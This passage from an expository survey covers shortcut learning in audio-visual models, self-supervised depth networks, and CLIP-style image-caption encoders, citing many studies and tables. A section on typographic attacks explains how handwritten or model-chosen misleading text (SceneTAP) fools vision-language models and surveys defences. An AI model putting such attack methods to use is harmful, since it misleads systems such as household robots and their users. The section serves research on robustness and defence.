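False positives also make up a large share of the training signal. Suppose a contrastive model gives a well-matched pair a probability of 0.87 and a snow-shovelling clip with pop music a probability of 0.01. The penalties are 0.14 and 4.6, so the mismatched clip counts about 33 times as much. Getting better at recognising snow or music won't reduce that penalty. The model can reduce it only by memorising the clip or by finding an incidental detail that the audio and video share, so false positives push it towards shortcuts.

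A weighted loss multiplies each pair's penalty by an estimate of how likely the pair is to be genuine. With a weight of 0.1, the snow-shovelling clip would contribute 0.46 instead of 4.6. The estimate usually has to come from a model's own similarity scores, because nobody has checked the pairs by hand. The loss may therefore also reduce the weight of genuine but unusual pairs, such as those with a rare instrument, which the model could learn the most from.

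Dubbed films help keep a model from relying on speech to match sound to pictures. Versions of a scene in different languages have different voices but the same pictures, and usually most of the same music and sound effects. If training treats every version's soundtrack as a correct match for the scene, the model still benefits from associating a street with traffic noise, but not with the words someone happens to say there. Dubbing does little to prevent reliance on added music, which is generally the same in every version.

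### Silence tests for models that locate sounds

A model can highlight the right object without using the sound. Arandjelović and Zisserman tested for this by pairing pictures with different sounds. When they paired a picture of a violin with the sound of drums, AVOL-Net highlighted nothing, and in a picture of a piano and a flute it highlighted whichever instrument was playing. This is good evidence that the model used the sound in these examples, but there were only a few, and they were selected.

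Juanola, Haro and Fuentes (2024) tested seven later models in *A Critical Assessment of Visual Sound Source Localization Models Including Negative Audio*. They paired every picture with its own sound, with silence, with random noise, and with an off-screen sound from a very different category, such as a vehicle noise with a picture of an animal. A model that uses the sound should highlight nothing in the last three cases.

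Most of the models gave similar peak scores to the right sound and to silence or an off-screen sound. In one example, a model called LVS highlighted almost the same region for a man's voice, a ukulele and silence. Another model, RCGrad, produced the same map for every sound.

Models of this kind had scored well because the usual evaluation highlights a fixed share of each picture, sometimes the exact area of the true object, so a model can never answer that nothing in the picture is making the sound. For nearly all the models, Juanola and colleagues instead set one cut-off, high enough that at least three quarters of the pictures with a wrong sound stayed blank. The low rate of false alarms in their results is therefore partly due to the cut-off, which also lowers scores when the sound is right. SSL-Align, one of the better models, fell from 53.1 to 16.7, and LVS fell from 38.6 to 2.3. Some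 of this drop occurs because the models are no longer given the object's size.

The test pictures mostly show one large object near the centre, so a model can easily find it without the sound by selecting the most prominent thing in view.

In *Learning from Silence and Noise for Visual Sound Source Localization* (2025), Juanola, Morais and colleagues added the test's silence and noise to the training data. They paired each picture with both, as well as with its own sound, and penalised the model for any similarity between the picture and the silence or noise. The table compares their model with the earlier model it builds on. The first three rows give the share of the picture that each model wrongly highlights.

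| Test on the VGG-SS collection | Earlier model | Trained with silence and noise |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.78% | 0.01% |
| Noise | 0.68% | 0.00% |
| Off-screen sound | 2.50% | 1.72% |
| Score with the right sound (higher is better) | 27.8 | 29.6 |

The training removed almost all false highlighting for silence and noise but less than a third of it for off-screen sounds. This is expected, because a model can detect silence from the soundtrack alone, just as AVE-Net could detect the 0.04-second timing, but to reject an off-screen sound it has to compare the sound with the picture. Passing the silence test is therefore necessary, but it is weak evidence that a model makes this comparison. The new model's improvement at search is better evidence. When given a picture, it returned a sound of the right category as its first result 24.6% of the time, up from 16.3%.

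### Encoders in 2025 and 2026

Current encoders still learn by matching sounds to pictures, but text now plays a large part. *Pushing the Frontier of Audiovisual Perception with Large-Scale Multimodal Correspondence Learning* (Vyas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes PE-AV, a Meta model trained on 92 million clips and then on a further 32 million. Its loss treats every possible pairing in a batch as a separate yes-or-no question, much like the original task. Given a silent video from AudioCaps, a collection of everyday sounds, PE-AV ranks the right soundtrack first 88.3% of the time, compared with 51.3% for ImageBind, an older model that links every modality to images.

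Only one of PE-AV's ten training objectives matches plain sound with plain video. The others involve captions, most of them machine-written. In the first round, a language model combined the output of two weak sound-captioning models with a description of the video. The description helped correct bad guesses, such as a caption that described a passing train as someone using a wrench on a typewriter. In a small blind comparison, the combined captions were better than those of one of the two models in 65% of cases and worse in 6.5%. However, the language model might also add a sound to a caption only because the video shows its source. A model trained on such captions would learn to expect the sound even when it is absent.

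Several embedding models released in 2026 put text, pictures and sound into one shared space. They include Google's commercial Gemini Embedding 2 and the smaller *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which anyone can download and run on their own device. No single ranking covers them all. On *MVEB* (2026), a benchmark for video embeddings, the largest PE-AV model scored higher than the 7-billion-parameter LCO-Embedding model at finding videos from their sound.

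Captions can't yet fully replace natural pairs of sound and picture. The models in *Fusion Embedding* (2026) were never trained on such pairs and connect sounds and images only through text. They scored 0.42 to 0.44 at matching sounds with images, compared with 0.72 for ImageBind, which was trained on such pairs. They did better than ImageBind at matching sounds with text, which is the kind of match they were trained on. A caption probably leaves out much of what a picture and its sound have in common.

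### When picture and sound disagree

Audio-visual language models take in a video with its soundtrack and answer questions in text. Many of them use the picture to answer questions about the sound. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025) replaced the soundtracks of test clips with silence and asked the models to name the sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite still chose the category that matched the original sound for 59.2% of the clips. When the soundtrack came from a different clip, the model's accuracy on the sound fell to almost zero, while its accuracy on the picture barely changed.

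*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (May 2026) reports similar mistakes in newer models. Wen, Mo and colleagues took videos of accidents, such as falls and breaking objects, and shifted, muted or swapped the sound. They then measured each model's accuracy on the original and altered clips. They compare the results to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues.

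| Model | Is the sound in time? (shifted) | Is there sound? (muted) | Does the sound fit? (swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9%, 46.5% | 100%, 13.4% | 93.6%, 18.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100%, 1.4% | 95.1%, 0.0% | 75.4%, 37.3% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8%, 13.7% | 100%, 19.0% | 95.8%, 4.9% |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 54.2%, 20.1% | 95.7%, 54.9% | 90.1%, 15.5% |

A model that always labels the sound as in time would score 100% on the original clips and 0% on the shifted ones, and Qwen3-Omni's scores were very close to those. Its perfect score on the original clips is therefore not evidence that it can judge timing.

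These models do represent the sound internally. Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, examined Qwen2.5-Omni, a smaller relative. Its descriptions of the sound scored 60% for accuracy with matching soundtracks and 23% with swapped ones. The researchers then decoded the model's internal representation of the sound into words, which covered 61.4% of the true sounds. When they blocked the answer's access to the picture in the model's late layers, accuracy returned almost to normal. Most of the loss therefore happens when the model combines the two signals to write its answer.

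Qwen2.5-Omni probably learned to infer sounds from pictures during training. Selvakumar and colleagues compared it word by word with a closely related model that takes only pictures and text. About 85% of the words Qwen2.5-Omni used for sounds were among the other model's top three choices. In ordinary videos, inferring sound from the picture rarely gives a wrong answer, because a video that shows a cello usually contains the sound of one.

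To measure how much each signal affects an answer, Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, recombined the pictures and sounds of two clips in all four ways. For each combination they recorded the model's margin, which is the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. Suppose the question is whether a cello can be heard, and a model has these invented margins in favour of "yes":

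| | Cello playing | Trumpet playing |
|---|---|---|
| Cello on screen | 3 | 1 |
| Trumpet on screen | −1 | −3 |

Changing the sound moves the margin by 2 on average, and changing the picture moves it by 4. The picture's share of the total effect is 4/(2 + 4), or 0.67, although it should be 0 for a question about sound. This model would also report a cello when the picture shows a cello but the sound is a trumpet. In the two families of open models that Ma and Lin tested, the share was about one half.

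Reinforcement learning did not help. A model that names the instrument from the picture is usually correct, so it receives the full reward. Some training runs added a reward from a second model that judged the first model's description of the video and its sound. In the three such runs that Ma and Lin measured fully, the influence of the picture grew.

Training on the recombined clips did help, with the correct answer always following whichever signal the question was about. On new questions, the picture's share fell from 0.56 to 0.22. This worked much better than blanking out one of the signals, because a missing picture never contradicts the sound. The improvement also carried over to a second collection, of everyday sounds. Wen and colleagues had more limited success with shifted clips. Training on these taught Qwen3-Omni to judge timing but hardly helped it notice muted or swapped sound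 until they added examples of those as well.

Ordinary benchmarks can hide the problem. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2026) tested a model without audio input on questions from Daily-Omni, a benchmark meant to require both sight and sound. The model scored 53.6%, while a model of the same size with audio input scored 57.7%. The gap was larger between versions that reason at length before answering, which scored 54.6% and 70.7%, so sound did help there. The team also removed every question that a model without audio input answered correctly at least once in 16 attempts, which left 237 of 1,197. This filter overstates how many questions can be answered without sound, because 16 random guesses at a question with four options will include a correct answer 99% of the time.

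Models do not always favor the picture over other signals. *C³PO* (2026), another benchmark with conflicting signals, found models relying on text or sound over what the video shows, though Gemini both generated the test items and was among the models tested. Chen and colleagues likewise found that a false caption in the question misled some models more than a swapped soundtrack did. In *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026), however, giving a model more video frames lowered its accuracy on questions about sound from 76.8% to 74.0%, while adding sound raised its accuracy on questions about the video from 61.5% to 77.2%.

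Models can also match sound to pictures when the picture alone is not enough. *Omni2Web* (2026) tests whether models can build a website from a recording with sound. Shifting the sound by five seconds, without changing its content, lowered the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash by 11.7 points and that of Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus by 13.7, so both models must have been relating what they heard to what was on screen at that moment. These models are newer than those in Wen and colleagues' test, but the task is also different. It is easier to guess the sound of a crash from the picture than to guess what someone is saying about a web page.

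## Learning depth from a second camera

In 2005 a driverless car named Stanley won the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race across the desert, partly because one of its sensors supplied labels for another. Its laser scanners could detect drivable ground only close to the car. The camera covered a much longer range, but its images didn't directly show which ground was safe to drive on. *Self-supervised Monocular Road Detection in Desert Terrain* (Dahlkamp, Kaehler and colleagues, 2006) describes how the lasers first identified a drivable patch just ahead. A program then learned what that patch looked like in the camera image and searched the rest of the image for similar ground, so it needed no prior description of a desert road. According to the race logs, the car could not have driven fast enough to win without the camera.

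A second camera can also provide the supervision. It costs less than a laser scanner and gives a signal for nearly every pixel. In KITTI, a widely used dataset recorded from a moving car, the laser measured depth for less than 5% of pixels.

### Rebuilding one view from the other

Two cameras mounted side by side record a nearby car at noticeably different positions in their images, and a distant tree at almost the same position. This difference in position is called disparity, and it gives the depth:

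Z = bf/d

Here Z is the distance to the object, b is the distance between the cameras, f is their focal length in pixels and d is the disparity in pixels. With cameras 0.54 metres apart and a focal length of 720 pixels, a disparity of 20 pixels means a distance of 19.4 metres, and 10 pixels means 38.9 metres.

Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, used such pairs to train MonoDepth, a network that estimates depth from one image. The network receives only the left image and predicts a disparity for every pixel. A program uses these disparities to rebuild the right image from the left image's pixels, then compares the result with the real right image. If the network has placed a car too close, the rebuilt car lands too far to the side, and training adjusts the disparity to reduce the mismatch. In practice, the network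 predicts disparities for both views, and the program rebuilds each view from the other. After training, the network needs only one camera.

A good reconstruction does not guarantee good depth. On a blank wall, many different disparities produce the same picture. Godard and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abrupt changes in disparity where the image has no edge, and another for disagreement between the two sets of disparities. A variant that used an earlier method of building the image and neither penalty produced plausible right-hand views, but only 69.0% of its depths were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, compared with 84.1% for MonoDepth. Mirrors and glass remain a problem because what is seen in them does not shift between the two views as an ordinary surface would.

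On another set of KITTI images, 80.3% of MonoDepth's predicted depths were within that factor, compared with 70.2% for an earlier network trained on laser measurements. But predicting the training set's average depth map for every image scored 63.8%. When the camera is always in the same place on the car, you can tell a lot about a pixel's depth from its position in the image.

### Cars pasted into the road

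These scores do not show how MonoDepth judges distance. In *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) considered the two cues most likely to work in KITTI's road scenes:

- Apparent size: Z = fH/h
- Vertical position: Z = fY/y

In the first formula, H is the object's true height and h is its height in the image. This formula works only if the network recognises the object and has learned how tall such objects are. In the second, Y is the height of the camera above the road, and y is how far below the horizon the object touches the ground in the image. The second formula works for any object, but only on flat ground and with a known camera position.

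Suppose the focal length is 720 pixels, the camera is 1.65 metres above the road, and a car touches the road 60 pixels below the horizon. The car is then 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 metres away. If the camera tilts up by 0.8 degrees, everything in the image moves down by about 10 pixels. A network that still assumes the old horizon will use 70 pixels and get 17.0 metres. The error grows with distance. For a car 59.4 metres away, the same tilt gives 39.6 metres. The tilt would hardly affect the size formula, since it barely changes the car's height in the image.

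To separate the two cues, van Dijk and de Croon cut out objects, mostly cars, and pasted them into free spaces in other images, in 1,862 combinations. They then altered each object as if it were moving away, up to three times its original distance. In one set of images they changed both its size and its position, as in a real scene. In the other two sets they changed only the size or only the position.

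When only the position changed, MonoDepth still tracked the distance, though its estimates were slightly too high and varied more. When only the size changed, its estimate stayed the same, even when the car shrank to a third of its original size. Three other networks also ignored size. One was trained on stereo pairs and laser measurements and two on ordinary video, so the result doesn't depend on one form of supervision.

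Vertical position would be a safe cue if the network located the horizon in each image. To check this, van Dijk and de Croon extended the road surface in MonoDepth's depth maps to infinite distance and compared the resulting horizon with the real one. They found a coefficient of 0.60, where 1 would mean that the network fully followed changes in the horizon and 0 that it ignored them. The natural changes in the horizon were small and hard to measure, so they also cropped images at different heights to imitate tilts of up to two or three degrees. An early version of their paper, which covers only MonoDepth, gives a coefficient of 0.71 for this test. With that much correction, the estimate in the example would be 18.9 metres instead of 17.0. The other networks also corrected only partly for both tilt and sideways roll.

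MonoDepth also did not reliably detect unfamiliar objects, such as a fridge or a dog, pasted onto the road. Its depth map showed flat road in their place. When a black shadow was added underneath, it detected the dog, and the fridge up to the edge between its doors. Cars in KITTI almost always have a dark shadow beneath them, and the network seems to have learned to rely on it. It could detect a plain black triangle and a car with its middle removed, but not a car without its bottom and side edges. A white bottom edge did not make objects detectable either, although its contrast with the road was similar.

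### A sound signal and a fixed camera

Colour fringes and the 0.04-second timing were accidental details that let a network solve the training task without learning the target. The stereo signal doesn't have this flaw, because rebuilding the second image requires the right depth except in cases such as reflections, blank surfaces and areas that only one camera can see. The shortcut probably comes from how people collected the images. KITTI's camera was fixed to a car, so its height barely varied and its tilt changed only a little with the suspension and the slope of the road. The position formula is therefore almost always right, and training on these image pairs does little to push the network towards another method. Better stereo cameras would not change that, but recordings from different heights and angles might.

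Van Dijk and de Croon caution that their tests do not establish the cause. Another possible cause is the design of convolutional networks, which detect the same pattern anywhere in an image but do not automatically recognise it at a different size. In *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* (2023), Mortimer and Wünsche repeated the tests on DPT, a partly transformer-based network that was trained on a larger mix of images before KITTI. DPT detected the fridge without a shadow and relied less on where objects touch the ground, but it also did not respond to changes in size alone. Since DPT differed from MonoDepth in both design and training data, the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

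Changing cameras greatly affected accuracy in Godard and colleagues' own tests. They trained MonoDepth on Cityscapes, another collection of German street scenes, and tested it on KITTI. Only 5.3% of its depths were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, but 86.2% were within a factor of 1.95. Most of the errors were therefore of a similar size, which suggests that the network's overall scale was wrong, not simply its interpretation of the scenes. Godard and colleagues suspected that the difference in camera calibration was the cause. The test does not show how much of the error came from the camera's height or angle.

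### The objection that people use the same cue

People also judge distance by vertical position, but the human experiments that van Dijk and de Croon review show them using it more flexibly, so it may still be fair to call a model's use of it a shortcut. Against a background that looks like a ceiling, people reverse the rule and see lower objects as farther away. Apparent size also affected people's judgments of the distance of cubes, even though they did not know the cubes' true size and had other cues available.

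Experiments with prism glasses suggest that people judge depth partly by how far an object lies below eye level, where they expect the horizon to be. This is also an assumption, and it can mislead them when glasses shift the view. The networks seem to rely more on an object's position in the image. Cropping an image moved the object and the horizon together, so the distance between them stayed the same, but the networks' estimates changed.

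An object's vertical position in the image is a legitimate cue to its depth. For a camera that will always stay on the same car on flat roads, it may even be the better cue, since the network can use it to place objects it has never seen. It becomes a shortcut when the network must estimate depth from any camera, because the network then also has to determine the camera's position.

### When the second view comes a moment later

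A single moving camera can also provide pairs of images, since each frame of a video shows the scene from a slightly different place. The network then has to estimate both the depth and how the camera moved, and the training usually assumes that nothing else moved. When something else does move, the signal can be wrong. For example, a car ahead that travels at the same speed as the camera stays in the same place in every frame. If only the camera were moving, only something extremely far away would do that, so networks can learn to give such cars infinite depth. A stereo pair avoids this problem because both cameras take their pictures at the same moment.

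Godard, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Digging Into Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, reduced the problem in a successor called Monodepth2. During training, Monodepth2 ignores any pixel that matches the neighbouring frame better before the correction for depth and camera motion than after it. This mask removes cars that keep pace with the camera, and whole frames shot while the camera is still. Together with two other changes, it lowered the average error from 14.0% to 11.5% of the true distance. Without the mask, the error was 12.0%. Training on stereo pairs gave 10.9%, with estimates in real units. Video from one camera is not enough to determine whether a street is full-sized or a miniature, so the researchers had to rescale the video-trained network's estimates using measured distances before scoring them.

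The mask doesn't cover an oncoming car, which moves through the image differently from a stationary object. *UM-Depth* (2025) still describes moving objects as a major source of error in self-supervised depth estimation. Its method measures how each pixel moves between frames and compares this with the movement expected if only the camera had moved. If the two differ, the pixel probably belongs to a moving object, and a mask marks it during training.

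### Large depth models in 2025 and 2026

Many current depth models no longer learn mainly from stereo or video. The survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026) reports that Depth Anything V2's teacher model learned depth entirely from synthetic images, starting from a network pretrained on unlabelled images. The training images are far more varied than KITTI's, but people still tend to hold their cameras level.

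In *Breaking the Horizontal Prior*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how accurately models estimate depth when the camera rolls to one side. The table shows the share of predicted depths within a factor of 1.25 of the truth, averaged over five collections. Marigold is a depth model adapted from an image generator. The last row shows a version of Depth Anything V2 that Tang and colleagues retrained.

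| Model | Level | Rolled up to 15° | Up to 45° | Up to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marigold | 88.6% | 85.9% | 81.4% | 76.5% |
| Depth Anything V2 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Retrained for roll | 92.0% | 91.6% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Tang and colleagues blame the training photographs, because most of the 20,000 they sampled were close to level. Their baseline model got worse as the images were rotated up to about 60 degrees, but improved again near 90. That supports their explanation, since angles near 90 are probably more common in the training data, perhaps because phones sometimes save a picture on its side. Training on rotated images helped, but the best results also required extra tasks whose answers don't depend on the camera's roll, such as deciding whether a shadow belongs to an object.

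These scores could hide other errors of the kind MonoDepth made, because the evaluation rescales and shifts each prediction to fit the true depths before scoring it. On flat ground, using half the camera's real height would halve every distance, and rescaling removes that error completely. For models that predict inverse distance, such as Depth Anything V2, the shift can also hide an error in tilt. The position formula gives 1/Z = y/(fY), so moving the horizon adds the same constant to every inverse distance. An error in roll would still show in the scores because its effect varies from left to right.

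*Sphere-Depth* (2026) tested models with a 360-degree camera rotated by up to 40 degrees in pitch and roll. Errors were generally lowest when the camera was level and grew towards the extremes, though models coped well with moderate changes.

One remedy is to give the model the camera's position and orientation. *DAPM* (2026), a system for drones, uses the camera's height, pitch, roll and field of view to calculate how far away flat ground would be at each pixel. The network receives these distances as an extra input but can predict different ones, because real terrain is uneven and the drone's position measurements contain errors.

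Large models do pick up other depth cues. *DepthCues* (2024) trained small classifiers on the representations of 20 vision models to judge things such as shadows and relative size, and Depth Anything V2 did best. These results show that the representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to estimate depth.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, can also misuse these cues. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found that many of them treat objects higher in the picture as farther away. Unlike MonoDepth, some were also misled by size, becoming less accurate when the farther object looked larger than the nearer one. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends such tests from rendered scenes to photographs, using depth sensors to find pictures in which size or vertical position suggests that the wrong object is nearer.

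## Learning to recognise images from web captions

Most vision-language models process pictures with an image encoder, and many of these encoders were trained on web images and their captions. Like a video's soundtrack, a caption already comes with its picture. People write captions for purposes other than labelling data, such as selling a lamp or sharing a holiday photo, but the words often name what the picture shows. The best-known encoder of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021.

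### How CLIP learns and classifies

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and names from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. Much of the text that accompanies photos is useless for teaching a model to recognise images. In an existing collection of 100 million photos, many titles were automatic file names and some descriptions only listed the camera's exposure settings. Only about 15 million photos had a title or description in ordinary English.

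CLIP has two encoders, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that turns a text into a list of the same length. Training uses the contrastive loss both from image to caption and from caption to image.

The researchers had first trained a model to predict each image's caption word for word. It learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times more slowly than a model that predicted the caption's words without their order. Training the model to match images with captions instead made learning another four times faster. People can describe the same picture in many ways, so the exact wording is hard to predict. Matching avoids this difficulty, but it also lets the model rely on any detail that singles out the right caption.

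CLIP can classify images without further training. The user writes a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence whose list of numbers is closest to the image's. The wording matters because a bare name can be ambiguous. ImageNet, for example, has one "crane" category for the bird and another for the machine. Putting "A photo of a" before each name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and combining 80 different wordings added another 3.5.

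The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network that had learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. An earlier attempt at classification from web text had reached only 11.5%. On 16 of 27 datasets, CLIP beat a classifier trained with labels on ResNet-50's representation. It was weak at counting objects, classifying satellite images and judging the distance to the nearest car. On the median dataset, a classifier trained on CLIP's own representation needed only about five labelled examples per category to do as well as CLIP did using sentences.

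By 2026 CLIP had several successors. OpenCLIP is an open-source version trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image-caption pairs. Google's SigLIP treats each image-text pair as a separate yes-or-no question, and Apple's AIMv2 learns by predicting pieces of images and the words of captions. Meta's DINOv2 doesn't use captions. But CLIP is still widely used, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes it as the basis of the image encoders in many modern vision-language models.

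### An apple labelled "iPod"

OpenAI's *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) showed that CLIP can mistake an object for whatever is written on it. Exploiting this weakness is called a typographic attack, and it requires only a pen and paper. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*, CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it, a dog as a pizza when the picture contained the word "pizza", and a poodle as a piggy bank when the picture had several dollar signs over the dog.

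For the dataset in *SCAM* (2025), nine people used their own phones to photograph objects next to misleading handwritten words. Each scene also has a photograph without the word and a version with the word added digitally. Comparing a model's answers across these versions tests whether the written word changes them. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, the misleading words reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across the 99 models tested on this dataset. The same study describes SceneTAP, which uses a language model to choose misleading text and a natural-looking place for it. This text misled leading vision-language models even in physical scenes.

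One type of defence switches off the parts of the encoder that pass on what the text says. *Dyslexify* (2025) searches for these parts among the attention heads, which move information between regions of the image. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that this search becomes less reliable in deeper models and offers an alternative that needs no labelled examples. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, a similar intervention in the image encoders of several vision-language models substantially improved their answers to questions about pictures with misleading text.

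### Captions that repeat the text in the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, traced CLIP's unintended ability to read to captions that repeat words shown in the images. They ran text-recognition software on the almost two billion images in LAION-2B and found text in 54.6% of them. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the image with exactly the same spelling. The share rose to about 30% with fuzzy matching, which allows for a few letters misread by the software.

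"Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text" uses the term "parrot captions" for captions that repeat text from the image. It reports them for images of book covers, posters, advertisements and presentation slides, among other things. If a novel's title is both on the cover and in the caption, a model can match the image to the caption by reading the title, without learning what a book looks like.

To measure how much CLIP relies on text in images, Lin and colleagues painted over that text and recalculated the match score, the cosine similarity between image and caption. As a control, they painted over the areas of each image where other images had text.

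| Images | Mean match score |
|---|---|
| Without text | 0.322 |
| With text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted over | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Only words from the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Control for words from the caption | 0.334 |

Painting over all the text lowered the score by about 0.04, four times as much as the control. The last two rows are the clearer test, because painting over only the caption's words lowered the score by 0.037, compared with 0.002 for its control. Some images scored higher without their text, for example when the text was a watermark unrelated to the caption.

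Lin and colleagues then trained new models from scratch on different subsets of LAION-2B. The table shows how accurately the ResNet-50 versions classified ImageNet pictures using sentences.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| 12 million, random | 36.0% |
| 12 million, no text in the image | 40.9% |
| 12 million, text in every image | 12.9% |
| 3 million, random | 20.4% |
| 3 million, text in every image but no word shared with the caption | 19.3% |
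| 3 million, at least 30% of caption words in the image | 3.1% |
| 3 million, all caption words in the image | 1.2% |

When the captions didn't repeat the text in the image, accuracy was only about a point below that of the random selection. Most of the loss came from repetition. Fully repeated captions also tend to be shorter, so some of the drop at full repetition may come from having fewer words to learn from. The models trained on text-heavy pairs were still good at matching a written word to a picture of that word, even though they hadn't learned to recognise objects.

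### Selecting data with the model's own score

This bias can reinforce itself when a model that has it is used to select training data for other models. LAION's developers used OpenAI's CLIP to filter their data and discarded pairs with a match score below 0.28. Suppose a picture without text scores 0.26 against its caption, so the pair is discarded. If the picture also contained words from the caption, they might add 0.037, the average effect in the test above, and the pair would be kept with a score of 0.297.

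OpenCLIP learned from the data selected this way. Lin and colleagues tested CLIP and OpenCLIP on images of single words on a blank background, and the mean match score between word and image was 0.317 for CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP. Using OpenCLIP to select the next dataset would probably favour text even more.

Pairs with higher scores can even be worse training data. Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how much their score fell when the text was removed. Pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3 had a mean score of 0.376, but a model trained on three million of them reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet. Pairs whose score rose had a lower mean of 0.319, and a model trained on three million of these reached 18.1%.

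Web captions repeat a lot of the text in their images even without filtering by CLIP. Conceptual 12M, a dataset selected by fixed rules without CLIP, has text in 37% of its images, and about 17% of its caption words appear in the image under fuzzy matching. A model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered web pairs scored 0.338 on the single-word test, higher than CLIP's score. Selection by CLIP probably adds to the repetition, but the datasets also differ in size and origin, so these comparisons can't show how much.

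As a remedy, Lin and colleagues removed every image in which the software found text, along with duplicates and low-quality pairs, which left 107 million pairs. A model trained on these scored only 0.163 on the single-word test. It reached 52.6% on ImageNet, compared with 63.3% for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, which was trained on almost four times as much data. Lin and colleagues still used CLIP's score to choose among the remaining pairs, with a threshold of 0.3. Without text in the images, CLIP can hardly score a pair highly by reading the image, but its other biases can still affect which pairs are kept.

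### When reading is useful

A model that ignored the text in images would be less useful, because logos, slogans and street signs are part of what a picture shows. Lin and colleagues tested this with BLIP, a model that can also answer questions and write captions. They trained one version on three million image-caption pairs with text in the images and another on three million without, then trained both further for each task.

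| Task | Trained without text | Trained only on images with text |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about ordinary photographs | 71.2% | 68.9% |
| Answering questions that require reading | 13.7% | 19.1% |
| Finding an ordinary photograph from its caption | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Finding a photograph with text from its caption | 31.8% | 70.1% |

Text in the training images greatly improved performance on the reading tasks but lowered scores on the others by a few points. Performance on the reading tasks fell again when training used only the pairs whose match score depended most on text, so even a model meant for reading needs other examples.

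If someone asks what a sign says, the text is the answer. If someone asks what is in a closed box labelled "iPod", the label is good evidence, and a person would use it too. The apple, however, is in plain view and contradicts its label. Reading is a shortcut when the task is to recognise the object and the model relies on the word instead. It is also a shortcut in training when the model learns to match words instead of learning what objects look like.

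CLIP has particular difficulty here because its image encoder does not receive the question, so it has to produce the same list of numbers whether the user wants to know about the apple or the note. Switching off the parts of the encoder that respond to written words should help with the apple, but it would probably make the note harder to read.

### Traces of the camera and the file

*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied cues that people usually can't see, unlike the note on the apple. Cameras, resizing and JPEG compression leave faint patterns in the pixels. These can help a model match images to captions if certain subjects tend to come from certain cameras or get the same processing. In LAION, for example, photos with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photos of plots of land. These patterns hint at what the whole picture shows,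 whereas the colour fringes in Doersch and colleagues' patch task revealed where a patch came from.

To measure how closely subjects and camera settings are linked, the researchers used Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two sets of categories:

V = √( χ² / (n(k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of images, and k is the number of categories in the smaller set. χ² measures how far the number of images in each combination of categories is from the number expected if the two sets were unrelated. It is the sum of the squared differences, each divided by the expected number for that combination. V is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is as strong as possible.

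Suppose 40 of 50 football photos and 10 of 50 land photos were taken with a long lens. If subject and lens were unrelated, each of the four combinations would have 25 photos. The actual counts each differ from 25 by 15, so χ² is 4 × 15²/25 = 36, and V is √(36/100) = 0.6.

#### The experiment with 22 JPEG settings

In ordinary ImageNet, the association between the categories and the JPEG settings is weak (V = 0.047). It is slightly stronger (V = 0.067) in a larger version with about 21,000 categories, and networks trained on that version were more sensitive to compression. Because the two versions differ in other ways, Stojnić and colleagues also controlled the association directly.

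They combined 11 levels of JPEG quality with two ways of storing colour to get 22 settings. They randomly assigned one setting to each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then recompressed every training picture, using its category's setting with probability p and a random one otherwise. This makes V roughly equal to p. At p = 1, knowing the setting narrows the choice from 1,000 categories to about 45.

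At p = 0, a simple classifier could hardly predict from the network's representation how a picture had been compressed. As p increased, it got better at this. It also got better at predicting resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, which the experiment had not linked to the categories. The network had apparently become more sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general.

When the association was strong, accuracy fell on the original test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule as the training pictures. Someone who had only the second test would have concluded that the shortcut improved the network.

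A comparison of the network's layers suggests how this happens. In a network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the early layers detect the compression and the later ones gradually discard that information. When the association in the training data is strong, the later layers keep the information.

#### Three sets of captions

The next experiment tested whether captions have the same effect as category labels. About 40 million LAION images still have a record of their camera settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and measured how strongly these were associated with the combination of manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. They then made three sets of 6.4 million pairs each:

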